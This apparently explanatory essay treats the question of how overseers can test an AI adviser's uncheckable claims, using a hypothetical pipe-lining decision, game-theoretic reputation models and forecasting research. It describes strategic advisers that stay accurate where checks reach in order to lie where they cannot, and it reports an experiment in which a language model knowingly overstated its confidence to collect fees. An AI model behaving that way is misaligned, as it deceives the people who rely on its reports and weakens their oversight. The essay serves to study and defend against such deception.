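# Testing an AI Adviser's Uncheckable Claims Through Their Checkable Consequences

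## How an adviser can spend earned trust where nobody can check

People cannot verify much of the advice they receive before they have to act on it. A patient cannot rerun a diagnosis, and an investor learns whether a fund was sound only after investing. People therefore usually believe advisers who have been right before. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what happens to advice when the adviser and the recipient want different things. The problem now extends to AI systems, which advise on software, medicine, engineering and scientific research, often to people with much less knowledge of the subject.

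A track record contains only claims that somebody could check. An adviser that has been right on all of them may still mislead on claims nobody can check, and if it has an aim of its own, it has good reason to be accurate on the ones people can.

### The pipe lining

Suppose a city's water mains are old and leak. Replacing them would take decades, but a manufacturer offers a new lining that crews can spray inside the existing pipes. The water department asks an AI adviser whether the lining is safe, and the adviser says it will not crack or release anything harmful into the water for fifty years. The city must decide this year because the funding expires in December.

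The department can check many of the adviser's claims, such as the thickness of the lining or the pressure at which a lined test pipe bursts, and the adviser has been right every time. But the department has to act before it can check the fifty-year claim, and it does not know whether the adviser's aim matches its own. Training could produce a bad aim without anyone intending it, by rewarding a system for answers people like or for products they go on to buy.

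The vocabulary for this problem is small, and the pipe case supplies an example for each term.

| Term | Meaning | In the pipe case |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The AI system (or person) that knows more and makes claims to someone who must act on them | The system that recommends the lining |
| Overseer | The person or body that receives the claims, runs the checks and decides how far to rely on them | The water department |
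| Checkable claim | A claim whose truth the overseer can establish in time to matter, at a cost it can bear | "The lining is three millimetres thick" |
| Uncheckable claim, C | A claim whose truth the overseer cannot establish before acting on it | "The lining will be safe for fifty years" |
| Consequence, E | A checkable event that is more likely if C is true than if C is false | A sample survives six months in hot water |
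| Link strength, k | The probability of E if C is true minus the probability of E if C is false | Survival has a 90% chance if the lining is safe and 40% if it is not, so k = 0.5 |
| Bayes factor | How many times more likely an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false | With the same figures, survival has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 |
| Strategic adviser | An adviser that knows the truth and reports whatever serves its own aim, given the checks it faces | A system that knows the lining will crack and recommends it anyway |
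| Uninformed adviser | An adviser that knows nothing useful but tries to pass the tests | A system that repeats the manufacturer's brochure |
| Exploitable trust | The largest gain an adviser can take by misreporting while looking, on every check, like an honest adviser | What the adviser gains if the city buys a bad lining after every check came out as it should |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 100 samples to which the adviser gives a 70% chance of survival, about 70 survive |
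| Proper scoring rule | A score for probability forecasts that is best in expectation when the forecaster states its true belief | Under the Brier score (squared error, lower is better), a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the sample survives and 0.64 if it fails |
| Coherence | The property that a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability, so that no set of bets against it wins in every outcome | Giving 70% to "safe for fifty years" and 60% to "safe for thirty" breaks it |
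| Proxy | A measurable outcome used in place of one that cannot be observed, or not in time | Chemicals in the water after one year, in place of harm over fifty |

Economists call statements like the fifty-year claim cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) defines it as communication in which the speaker's payoff depends on the truth and on what the listener does, but not on the words. He puts verifiable information at the other extreme, where the speaker can send only the true message. The thickness claim is close to that extreme because the listener can check it with calipers.

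### Sobel's model of credibility

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyzes what happens when a decision-maker must rely on an informed person whose motives are uncertain. The informed person is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each of many rounds, the informed person learns a fact and reports it, truthfully or not. The decision-maker acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others.

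In the model, the friend tells the truth by assumption. The enemy chooses between lying now, which brings a gain but means it is never believed again, and telling the truth, which brings a small loss but keeps its credibility for a later round with more at stake.

Suppose there are twenty rounds with a stake of 1 and a final round with a stake of 100. A decision-maker who follows a true report gains the stake, one who follows a false report loses it, and the enemy's payoff is the opposite. An enemy that lies in round one gains 1 and then nothing, because the decision-maker ignores it from then on. An enemy that tells the truth for twenty rounds loses 20, then lies in the last round and gains 100, which leaves it 80 ahead. More generally, if continued trust is worth V to the enemy, a lie at stake s brings s and the truth brings V − s, so the enemy tells the truth when stakes are small and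 lies once 2s exceeds V.

This can work even on a rational decision-maker. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that the adviser is a friend. In the last round, its expected payoff from following the report is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so it follows the report even if it knows what an enemy would do.

An enemy has a harder time if the decision-maker starts out only 40% confident that the adviser is a friend. The decision-maker will not follow the adviser in the last round unless a clean record has raised that confidence to at least 50%, which can happen only if some enemies would have lied earlier. If one enemy in three lies early, 40% of all advisers are friends with clean records and 60% × 2/3 = 40% are enemies with clean records, so a clean record raises confidence to exactly 50%. Morris (1997), who built on the model, describes an enemy that sometimes tells the truth to invest in its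 reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the wider literature similarly: advisers typically build trust first, then exploit it, and the exploitation destroys the trust.

Sobel also drew a hopeful lesson, that reputation can sustain long arrangements without binding contracts. But this depends on the decision-maker finding out about the lie, which in the pipe case may take forty years. An enemy that lies about something nobody can check keeps its credibility, so it can lie about the next uncheckable thing too. Over five such decisions with a stake of 100 each, it gains 500 from the lies and still gives up only 20 by telling the twenty small truths.

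### What twenty right answers prove

Suppose that the adviser has answered twenty checkable yes-or-no questions about pipes, all correctly, and that an honest adviser would always get such questions right. How much the record says for the adviser's honesty depends on what the dishonest alternative would have done. The overseer's odds on honesty after seeing the record are

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

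and the first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. Starting from a 90% belief in honesty, the answer changes a great deal with the rival.

| Rival to the honest adviser | Its chance of twenty right answers | Bayes factor for honesty | Belief in honesty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | about one in a million | about 1,000,000 | practically 100% |
| Lies on one checkable claim in ten | 0.12 | 8.2 | 98.7% |
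| Strategic, truthful wherever checks reach | 1 | 1 | 90% |

The record offers no protection against a strategic adviser, and neither would two hundred right answers. They would prove that the adviser knows about pipes, but not that it will share that knowledge when it matters.

Suppose the department gives the lining an even chance of being safe before it hears any advice, and puts the chance that its adviser is strategic at 10%. An honest adviser knows the truth and reports it, while a strategic one always recommends the lining. On hearing "safe", the department should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91% sure that the lining is safe. If it follows the advice, it has a 9% chance of burying a bad lining under the whole city, and more correct burst-pressure figures will not reduce that chance.

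All this depends on the assumption that a strategic adviser would be accurate on every checkable claim. That assumption fails if the adviser cannot tell which claims the overseer will check, or if lying about the fifty years would force it to get something checkable wrong.

### When a reputation for honesty works, and when it bends

In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes a dishonest adviser. Real advisers also make honest mistakes, which makes lies harder to identify. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisers whose private information is noisy and found that opportunists could manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. For example, if an honest adviser is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a dishonest one with the same information who reverses one report in ten is still right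 82% of the time. A single error is then only 1.8 times as likely from the dishonest adviser as from the honest one.

Reputation can help keep an adviser honest when its audience sees whether its word held. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that announces what it will do before each customer decides whether to trust it. Later customers learn whether it kept its word. A patient firm can secure a good outcome this way, provided customers are slightly unsure which actions are open to it. Each time customers doubt an honest firm and it keeps its promise anyway, later customers learn from that, so the doubt can last only a limited number of rounds. This year's customers can't learn this way from a promise about 2076, because they can't yet see whether it will be kept.

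The common advice to start an adviser on small decisions and promote it gradually also depends on misconduct coming to light. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, give that advice a formal basis. When the potential conflict of interest is large and the initial reputation poor, the best arrangement in their model starts with small stakes and raises them over time. A bigger conflict calls for a smaller start and steeper growth. The party with the hidden bias is the one who receives the information and decides, the reverse of Sobel's situation. That party behaves well early on because it stands to gain more later. But the model assumes that both sides see their payoffs at the end of every period and that misconduct comes to light at once. Without that feedback, gradual promotion would still bring a hostile adviser to the large decisions.

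Morris shows that tests of loyalty can also lead an honest adviser to distort her advice. In one of his examples, an investment adviser cares only about her clients but knows that dishonest colleagues push stocks they want to get rid of. She may hold back a good tip because giving it would make her look like one of them. In the pipe case, an honest system might talk down a sound lining because a system serving the manufacturer would praise it. Morris finds that if the decision at hand is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the honest adviser tells the truth, and if it is unimportant enough, no equilibrium conveys any information. He assumes that a bad adviser always pushes in one known direction, so the result does not carry over to every kind of dishonesty. Still, it is a reason to be wary of testing an adviser mostly on unimportant decisions.

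### The Confidence Game

None of these models involves an AI system. In *The Confidence Game* (October 2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti built one that does, then put a language model into it.

A user faces a task in each of two periods. She can do it herself, which takes effort e and always works, or pay a smaller fee c to an AI agent, which may fail. Success is worth r. Only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it, and its true chance of success, which is ρ⁺ on an easy task and ρ⁻ on a hard one. It reports one of these two figures, and she decides whether to delegate. Delegating is the better choice when her estimate of the agent's chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. With a reward of 10, an effort of 6 and a fee of 2, the threshold is 60%.

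The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able or less able. An honest agent reports its true chance of success. A strategic agent maximises its fees, with weight δ on the current fee and 1 − δ on the next. The user learns whether the task succeeded only if she delegates it.

Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium here. If the user believes that all agents report honestly, she takes a report of high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and she blames any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and suffer nothing if the task fails.

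How much a strategic agent inflates its confidence depends on its reputation, at least when the user delegates only on high reports. If its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs by claiming high confidence on every hard task, however patient it is. If a failure would lose it the next fee, a bluff gains δ now and loses (1 − δ)(1 − ρ⁻) on average later, so it bluffs every time only when δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1 − ρ⁻. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. Like Sobel's enemy, it exploits trust more when it has more of it, bluffing on a larger share of these tasks as the user's belief in its honesty and ability rises.

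An agent can also understate its confidence so that the user turns it down and never sees it fail. Arghal and colleagues show that this happens only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

In the experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any gap between that chance and the confidence it reported. The experiment covered 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones, so almost all the distortion was overstated confidence. In 75 of the 100 combinations, it bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks.

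The model also bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium is to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the model's mistaken beliefs about the user. It estimated a 68% chance that she would delegate on a high report when she was certain to, and it underestimated how secure its reputation was. In 95% of cases it sent the report that was best by its own estimates. The lower rate of bluffing is not very reassuring, because a model that understood its user better would presumably bluff more.

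In a further test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by about 19 inside the game. Among answers it gave at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it. A user who sees "90%" cannot tell which of these accuracy rates applies.

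Arghal and colleagues also measured the harm from the bluffing in the first experiment. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knows exactly how the agent distorts, about 71% of that loss remains, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. By discounting the agent's reports, she can therefore recover only about 29% of the loss.

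The experiment leaves much open about the pipe case. A user who delegated saw whether the task succeeded and could hold a failure against the agent, so the experiment did not test claims whose truth stays hidden. In the theory, agents whose reputation a failure cannot hurt inflate their claims without limit, and any adviser making a claim that nobody can check is in that position. But this is an extrapolation, and language models might behave differently when nothing can expose them. The game also had only two periods and no variation in stakes, so it did not test whether a model would stay truthful on many small matters in order to lie about a large one. The researchers built the fees into the game, the user was a formula, and the agent's claims were about its own chances of success, a narrower subject than how a polymer ages. The experiment does show that a current model that knew the true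 figure often reported a different one when that paid.

### Tying the claim to something checkable

A track record alone fails because the uncheckable claim is not connected to anything the overseer can test. Three tactics try to connect them. The overseer can have the adviser commit to predictions that the claim implies, such as how lining samples will fare in hot water before the December deadline. It can compare the claim with the adviser's other statements. For example, a promise that a lining will last fifty years is hard to reconcile with the adviser's answer to another question, which forecast that most such linings will need repair within twenty. It can also score the adviser on proxies that can be measured later, such as what the water contains one year and five years after the work. Those results come too late for this year's decision, but the scoring can still affect what the adviser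 stands to gain or lose by its answer.

Each tactic makes some lies harder, and a strategic adviser will look for the lies it doesn't affect. So we should ask how much exploitable trust each tactic leaves, which depends on the link strength and on how much the adviser loses when a check fails. With only a track record, that amount is everything the adviser gains when a city lines its pipes on the adviser's word.

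## Getting the adviser to commit to predictions its conclusion implies

The water department can ask the adviser how a lining that will last fifty years should behave in a laboratory test completed by November, and how a bad one would behave in the same test. If it gets both answers in writing before anyone runs the test, the result will be evidence for or against the fifty-year claim.

The procedure has five steps:

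1. Sort the adviser's claims into checkable and uncheckable ones.
2. For each uncheckable claim C, have the adviser name consequences, each with a date and a precise description.
3. For each consequence E, record the probability of E if C is true and the probability of E if C is false, before anyone knows the outcome.
4. Write down what would excuse a miss, and how anyone could tell that it had happened.
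5. Observe the outcome and change the belief in C by the amount that the recorded numbers require.

For the pipe lining, one entry in the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Uncheckable claim, C | The lining will not crack or release anything harmful into the water for fifty years |
| Consequence, E | At least nine of ten lined pipe sections show no visible crack after four months in water at 80 °C, under pressure that rises and falls twice an hour |
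| Date and observer | 15 November, a laboratory that the department hires |
| Probability of E if C is true | 0.9 |
| Probability of E if C is false | 0.3 |
| What would excuse a miss | The water left the range of 75 to 85 °C for more than an hour, according to a temperature logger that the laboratory keeps |

The pressure makes this test harsher than a plain hot-water bath, so fewer bad linings would survive it.

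The details matter because a vague prediction can hardly fail. A prediction passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test if somebody who saw the future perfectly could say whether the event happened without asking what the words meant. "The lining will perform well" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as performing well. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock call the difficulties of scoring forecasts formidable, but add that an investment of millions would pay for itself if it made a multi-trillion-dollar mistake even slightly less likely.

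### Sorting the claims

There is evidence against letting the adviser do the sorting itself, even though it looks like clerical work. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgement. For example, code can check whether a firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but deciding whether its disclosures are adequate takes judgement. Rhodes took 832 conditions from six collections, including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. Four models from three companies labelled each condition under several versions of the instructions, producing about 22,000 labels.

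The models almost always agreed where the answer was obvious, but on the regulatory text their agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction of their errors also changed with the material. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly called 1% of the judgement conditions checkable in the regulatory text and 71% in the credit agent's rules. All four models erred toward calling conditions checkable in the agent's rules, and even when they did so unanimously, they were wrong about one time in six.

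One of those rules forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. The record has a field for consent, but the agent fills it in, so checking that field would only show that the agent agrees with its own account. The department has the same problem if its adviser reports that the test pipes showed no cracks and nobody else has looked at the pipes.

Rhodes's evidence has weaknesses. A language model supplied most of the "right" answers for the regulatory text, the credit agent contributed only 73 conditions, and the four models are now old. However, a newer reasoning model did worse, wrongly calling 92% of the judgement conditions in the agent's rules checkable. Agreement was low, at 0.34 to 0.48, on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. Rhodes asked a narrower question than the department's, since an engineer's judgement can establish some things that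 code can't. Even so, the department should do the sorting itself, and call a claim checkable only once somebody has written down the check and shown that it works on data the adviser doesn't control.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

Suppose the department starts with an even chance that the lining is safe. If the pipes pass, its belief should become

$$P(C\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E\mid C)\,P(C)+P(E\mid \text{not-}C)\,P(\text{not-}C)}=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=0.75$$

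If they fail, the same formula with 0.1 and 0.7 in place of 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.125. The department should expect a pass 60% of the time, so a failure is less expected and moves the belief further. Averaged over both results, the belief stays at 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. It has to, because anyone who expects a test to leave them more convinced on average should already be more convinced.

Other predictions are worth much less.

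| Prediction | If C is true | If C is false | Link strength, k | Belief after a hit | Belief after a miss | Average change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipes survive four months of heat and pressure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Fewer than ten customers on a trial street complain about the taste in the first month | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The lining sets within a day | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

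The last column equals 2p(1 − p)k, where p is the belief before the test and k is the link strength, so the average amount the department learns is proportional to k. The department would need six independent hits like the one about taste to match one hit in the heat test. Ten trial streets that draw on the same reservoir don't count as ten independent tests.

The prediction that the lining will set within a day doesn't test the claim, because people who think it will crack in year thirty expect that too. An adviser could get twenty such predictions right and leave the department no better able to judge the claim. Precise predictions can also have this problem, and an adviser that knows nothing about pipes could make them. Economists have proved that an ignorant adviser can fake theories that data could in principle refute. For each prediction, the overseer should therefore ask what someone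 who rejects the claim would expect to see.

A claim can usually be false in more than one way. Suppose the department thinks a bad lining has a 75% chance of being one that cracks and a 25% chance of being one that slowly leaches chemicals. Linings that crack pass the heat test 10% of the time, while linings that leach pass it 90% of the time, just like safe ones. The chance that a bad lining passes is therefore 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, the number on the record. When the pipes pass, the chance that the lining will crack falls from 37.5% to about 6%, but the chance that it will leach rises from 12.5% to about 19%. The department is right to be more confident that the lining is safe, but most of its remaining doubt now concerns a fault that the heat test can't detect.

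### Who writes the predictions

The adviser usually knows best what its claim implies, so it makes sense for the adviser to propose the predictions, but it also has the most to gain from choosing them badly. Suppose it knows that 85% of bad linings would pass the heat test but reports 30%. A pass would then raise the department's confidence in the claim to 75%, when the correct figure would have raised it only to 51%.

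Recording the numbers in advance gives some protection, because a low probability that the pipes pass with an unsafe lining makes a pass stronger evidence of safety but also makes a failure stronger evidence against it. If the adviser records 0.3, a failed test lowers the belief that the lining is safe to 0.125, compared with 0.4 if it records 0.85. But an adviser that expects the pipes to pass whether or not the lining is safe risks little by understating this probability.

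The department would struggle to detect this from results alone. Suppose the adviser did the same on forty claims, half of them true. About 35 of its predictions would come true, rather than the 24 implied by the recorded numbers. But about 35 would also come true if the recorded numbers were right and 38 of the claims were true.

The second probability should therefore come from someone other than the adviser, preferably from cases where the truth is already known. The laboratory could run the heat test on linings of makes that have since cracked in other cities and count how many pass.

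Honest advisers also neglect this number. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost twenty years. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, few of them spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their view were wrong. When Tetlock broke down their predictions, he found that they had almost always assumed they were right when giving odds.

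A rival, such as a firm that replaces pipes, has the opposite motive and might propose a test that most safe linings fail. Suppose safe linings pass it 40% of the time and bad ones 10%. A failed test should then lower the department's belief that the lining is safe from 0.5 to 0.4. If the rival gets the pass rates recorded as 90% and 30%, the same failure lowers that belief to 0.125.

Scientists who disagree sometimes try to resolve the conflict through adversarial collaboration, in which they jointly design studies to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). This could help an overseer because each side has a reason to object to numbers skewed in the other's favor. The overseer could use a second AI system as the rival. But Rhodes's four models made the same mistakes on the credit agent's rules, so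 a rival that resembles the adviser may miss its errors.

Another arrangement is to have the people who know most propose the predictions and somebody else rate them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation whose studies Tetlock helps to run, tried this on whether AI will have caused human extinction by 2100, a much harder question than the pipe lining. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which starts with interviews. Researchers asked 21 specialists in AI and existential risk, and three "superforecasters" with outstanding records on general questions, how likely they thought extinction was. They then asked which events, each at least 10% likely, would change that estimate substantially.

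The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One concerns AI systems taking over administrative powers by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their belief about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues combined these estimates into a score for how much a forecaster would expect to learn from the answer. They compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025).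 Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is decent evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces better tests than picking events that are in the news. But forecasters would still learn very little from even the best questions. The highest-scoring one gave them on average 6.3% of what they would learn from being told the final answer, against 0.28% for the best popular question. The process also took a lot of work, with more than twenty interviews and 75 questions to write, and there were only eight raters. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

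Even the direction of an update can be uncertain. The experts in this study considered extinction more likely if AI systems had taken over administrative powers. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, a group that overlapped substantially with them considered extinction less likely after a series of AI disasters that killed many people or caused great damage. Their main reason was that such disasters would push society to respond. When a reader asked about the first result, the institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event and that the events differed. Both views are reasonable before the event, so an adviser that had not committed to one could adopt whichever suited it afterwards.

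The forecasters also only estimated how much each event would change their views. The questions don't begin to resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet compare those estimates with what the forecasters actually do.

### What experts did when their predictions failed

Tetlock made such a comparison in the part of his book on what he called reputational bets. Experts committed in advance to odds on events under competing views, and these odds determined how far they should change their minds once the outcome was known. He sorted the experts by style of thinking into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones and are readier to doubt themselves. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the share of the required change that each group made. The last three columns of the table below apply those shares to the heat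 test, starting from a belief of 0.5.

| | Share of the required change after a hit | Share after a miss | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | Average belief after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's theorem | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Foxes | 60% | 59% | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Hedgehogs | 80% | 19% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Foxes changed their confidence too little, but about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Hedgehogs raised theirs when they were right but hardly lowered it when they were wrong, and some became more confident after a wrong prediction. If the department treated evidence as the hedgehogs did, the test would raise its confidence by nine points on average, when it should expect no change. Even if the lining was bad, the department's confidence would rise by about one point on average, when it should fall by about 19. So an adviser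 recommending a bad lining would lose nothing on average by asking for the test.

The experts had reasons for not paying up. LeCompte lists seven of them:

- The test was logically flawed.
- An unlikely outside shock intervened.
- The predicted event nearly happened.
- The forecast was right, but the timing was off.
- The future is hopelessly unpredictable.
- Given the stakes, it was the right mistake to make.
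- It was just bad luck.

Collins notes that experts often claimed to have been nearly right when they missed, but almost none said that others deserved the same allowance. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. A written record deals with faulty memory, and the department can avoid this bias in judging misses by working out the new belief itself from the recorded numbers instead of asking the adviser how much the miss should count.

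Tetlock studied people, and language models may react differently when their predictions fail. But the overseer is usually a person or a group of people, and an official who has already recommended the lining to the city council has her own reasons to excuse a failed prediction.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

An excuse for a failed prediction may be true. The pipes may fail because the heater broke and boiled them, which has no bearing on how they would fare under a street. The claim that the lining is safe implies that the pipes will pass only if we also assume that the bath kept its temperature, that the laboratory sprayed the samples the way the crews will, and that four months at 80 °C age a polymer about as much as decades in the ground do. If the pipes fail, either the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, so anyone determined to keep believing the claim can always blame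 an assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who raised it for experiments in physics, and W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general.

We can at least use probability to divide the blame for a failed test between the heater and the lining. Suppose that the heater goes wrong in one test out of ten and ruins any lining, and that when it works, a safe lining always passes and a bad one passes a third of the time. A safe lining then has a 0.9 chance of passing and a bad one 0.3, which are the two probabilities on the record. After a failed test, the chance that the heater was at fault rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance that the lining is safe falls from 50% to 12.5%. The adviser may well say that the heater must have been at fault. Without further evidence, the department should think that this is probably wrong but can't rule it out.

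If the temperature logger shows that the heater failed, the test was void and the belief returns to 0.5. If it shows that the heater worked, then on these simple assumptions the lining can't be safe. So it helps to write the excuse down beforehand, together with the evidence that would establish it. The department can then check the excuse, and no longer has to weigh one that the adviser thought of after the pipes had cracked.

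Excuses have to apply to hits as well as misses, so if the water was too cool for a failure to count, a pass shouldn't count either. The recorded probabilities also already allow for some bad luck. An adviser that gave a safe lining a 0.9 chance of passing has allowed for one safe lining in ten to fail, so it can't cite bad luck again when the pipes fail.

Suppose the department accepts an excuse after each failure and reruns the test, up to three times. A bad lining would then pass at least once 66% of the time, and a safe one 99.9% of the time. If the department knows only that the lining passed within three attempts, its belief that the lining is safe should move to 0.60, rather than the 0.75 that a pass on the second or third attempt seems to justify.

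No list will cover everything that can go wrong. A flood in the laboratory is a good excuse even if nobody wrote it down. The department can have an outside engineer rule on unforeseen problems before she learns whether the pipes passed. The department should also count the excuses it accepts. If an adviser needs one for every second test, the probabilities it puts on the record are probably wrong.

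None of this solves the problem of side assumptions that the department can't check either. It is uncertain whether four months at 80 °C have the same chemical effect as fifty years at 10 °C, and the test is only as reliable as that assumption. A skilful adviser could steer the department towards a test with a hidden assumption that the adviser knows to be false. The department can have the rival look for such assumptions, or draw its checks at random from a longer list so that the adviser can't settle on one favourable test.

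### How much near-term predictions can settle

Even when people act in good faith and choose their numbers carefully, short-term tests may provide little evidence about a long-term claim. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results in detail, and Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) was published in *Risk Analysis*. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about the risk.

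Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", which are events, mostly by 2030, whose outcome would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants whose estimates fell attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

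The two groups' best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each group, the answer would narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants would learn most from developments in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Common topics of debate, such as the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in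 many of its abilities, were weak cruxes. In an earlier tournament that the institute ran, the experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. When both sides make the same short-term predictions, checking those predictions can't settle which side is right.

How far a test moves someone also depends on their starting estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. She gives some event a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. By her numbers, the event is about 3.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That makes it stronger evidence than a pass in the heat test, which is three times as likely if the lining is safe, but it would raise her estimate only to 3.4%. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% would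 need seven independent results as strong as a pass in the heat test to reach 50%. By the formula 2p(1 − p)k, a test with the heat test's link strength would move the department, which starts from an even chance, by 30 points on average, and the 0.12% sceptic by about a seventh of a point.

The study doesn't show that the method fails in general. It had few participants, from opposite ends of the debate, and the estimated value of each crux depends on people's guesses about how they would react to it. Other people might find better questions, and the institute has invited them to try. The institute also points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would bring them together, because they would already disagree less if they had one.

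The fifty-year claim has a similar but milder difficulty. A lining that will crack in year thirty may look exactly like a sound one for its first twenty-nine years, so a year of clean results under a real street would be weak evidence. The heat test gives better evidence only because heat may speed up the process that causes the cracks. Where nothing speeds up the process, even an honest adviser may have no strong near-term prediction to offer. A strategic adviser has reason to favour such claims, because it can support them with many careful predictions that will come true whether or not the claims are true.

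## Choosing which consequences to check

A lining that is safe for fifty years should survive heat and pressure, stick to wet iron, stretch when the ground shifts, and tolerate chlorine, among other things. The department's engineers might list twenty such requirements, but the laboratory has time for only three or four tests before December, so someone has to choose which requirements to test.

The adviser shouldn't know in advance which consequences will be checked. If it knows that the laboratory will test heat and chlorine, it can recommend a lining that resists both but fails in other conditions. The department should therefore collect the adviser's claims and the samples first and choose the tests afterwards. A random number generator is better for this than an engineer's judgement, because people have habits, and an AI system that has seen many of their past checks might predict the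 next one.

### What a random check can catch

If the lining fails one of the twenty requirements, a single random check finds the fault with probability 1/20. If it fails v of them, and the department returns each requirement to the list after drawing it, the chance that n checks find at least one fault is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{v}{20}\right)^n$$

| Requirements the lining fails, out of 20 | Chance that one check finds a fault | Checks for a 95% chance, with repeats | Checks for a 95% chance, without repeats |
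|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 2 | 10% | 29 | 16 |
| 5 | 25% | 11 | 9 |

Checking each of the twenty requirements once would settle the matter, so the figure of 59 checks is more useful for things that come in large numbers. If one in twenty of the city's lined joints leaks, 59 joints chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one that leaks, whether the city has ten thousand joints or a million.

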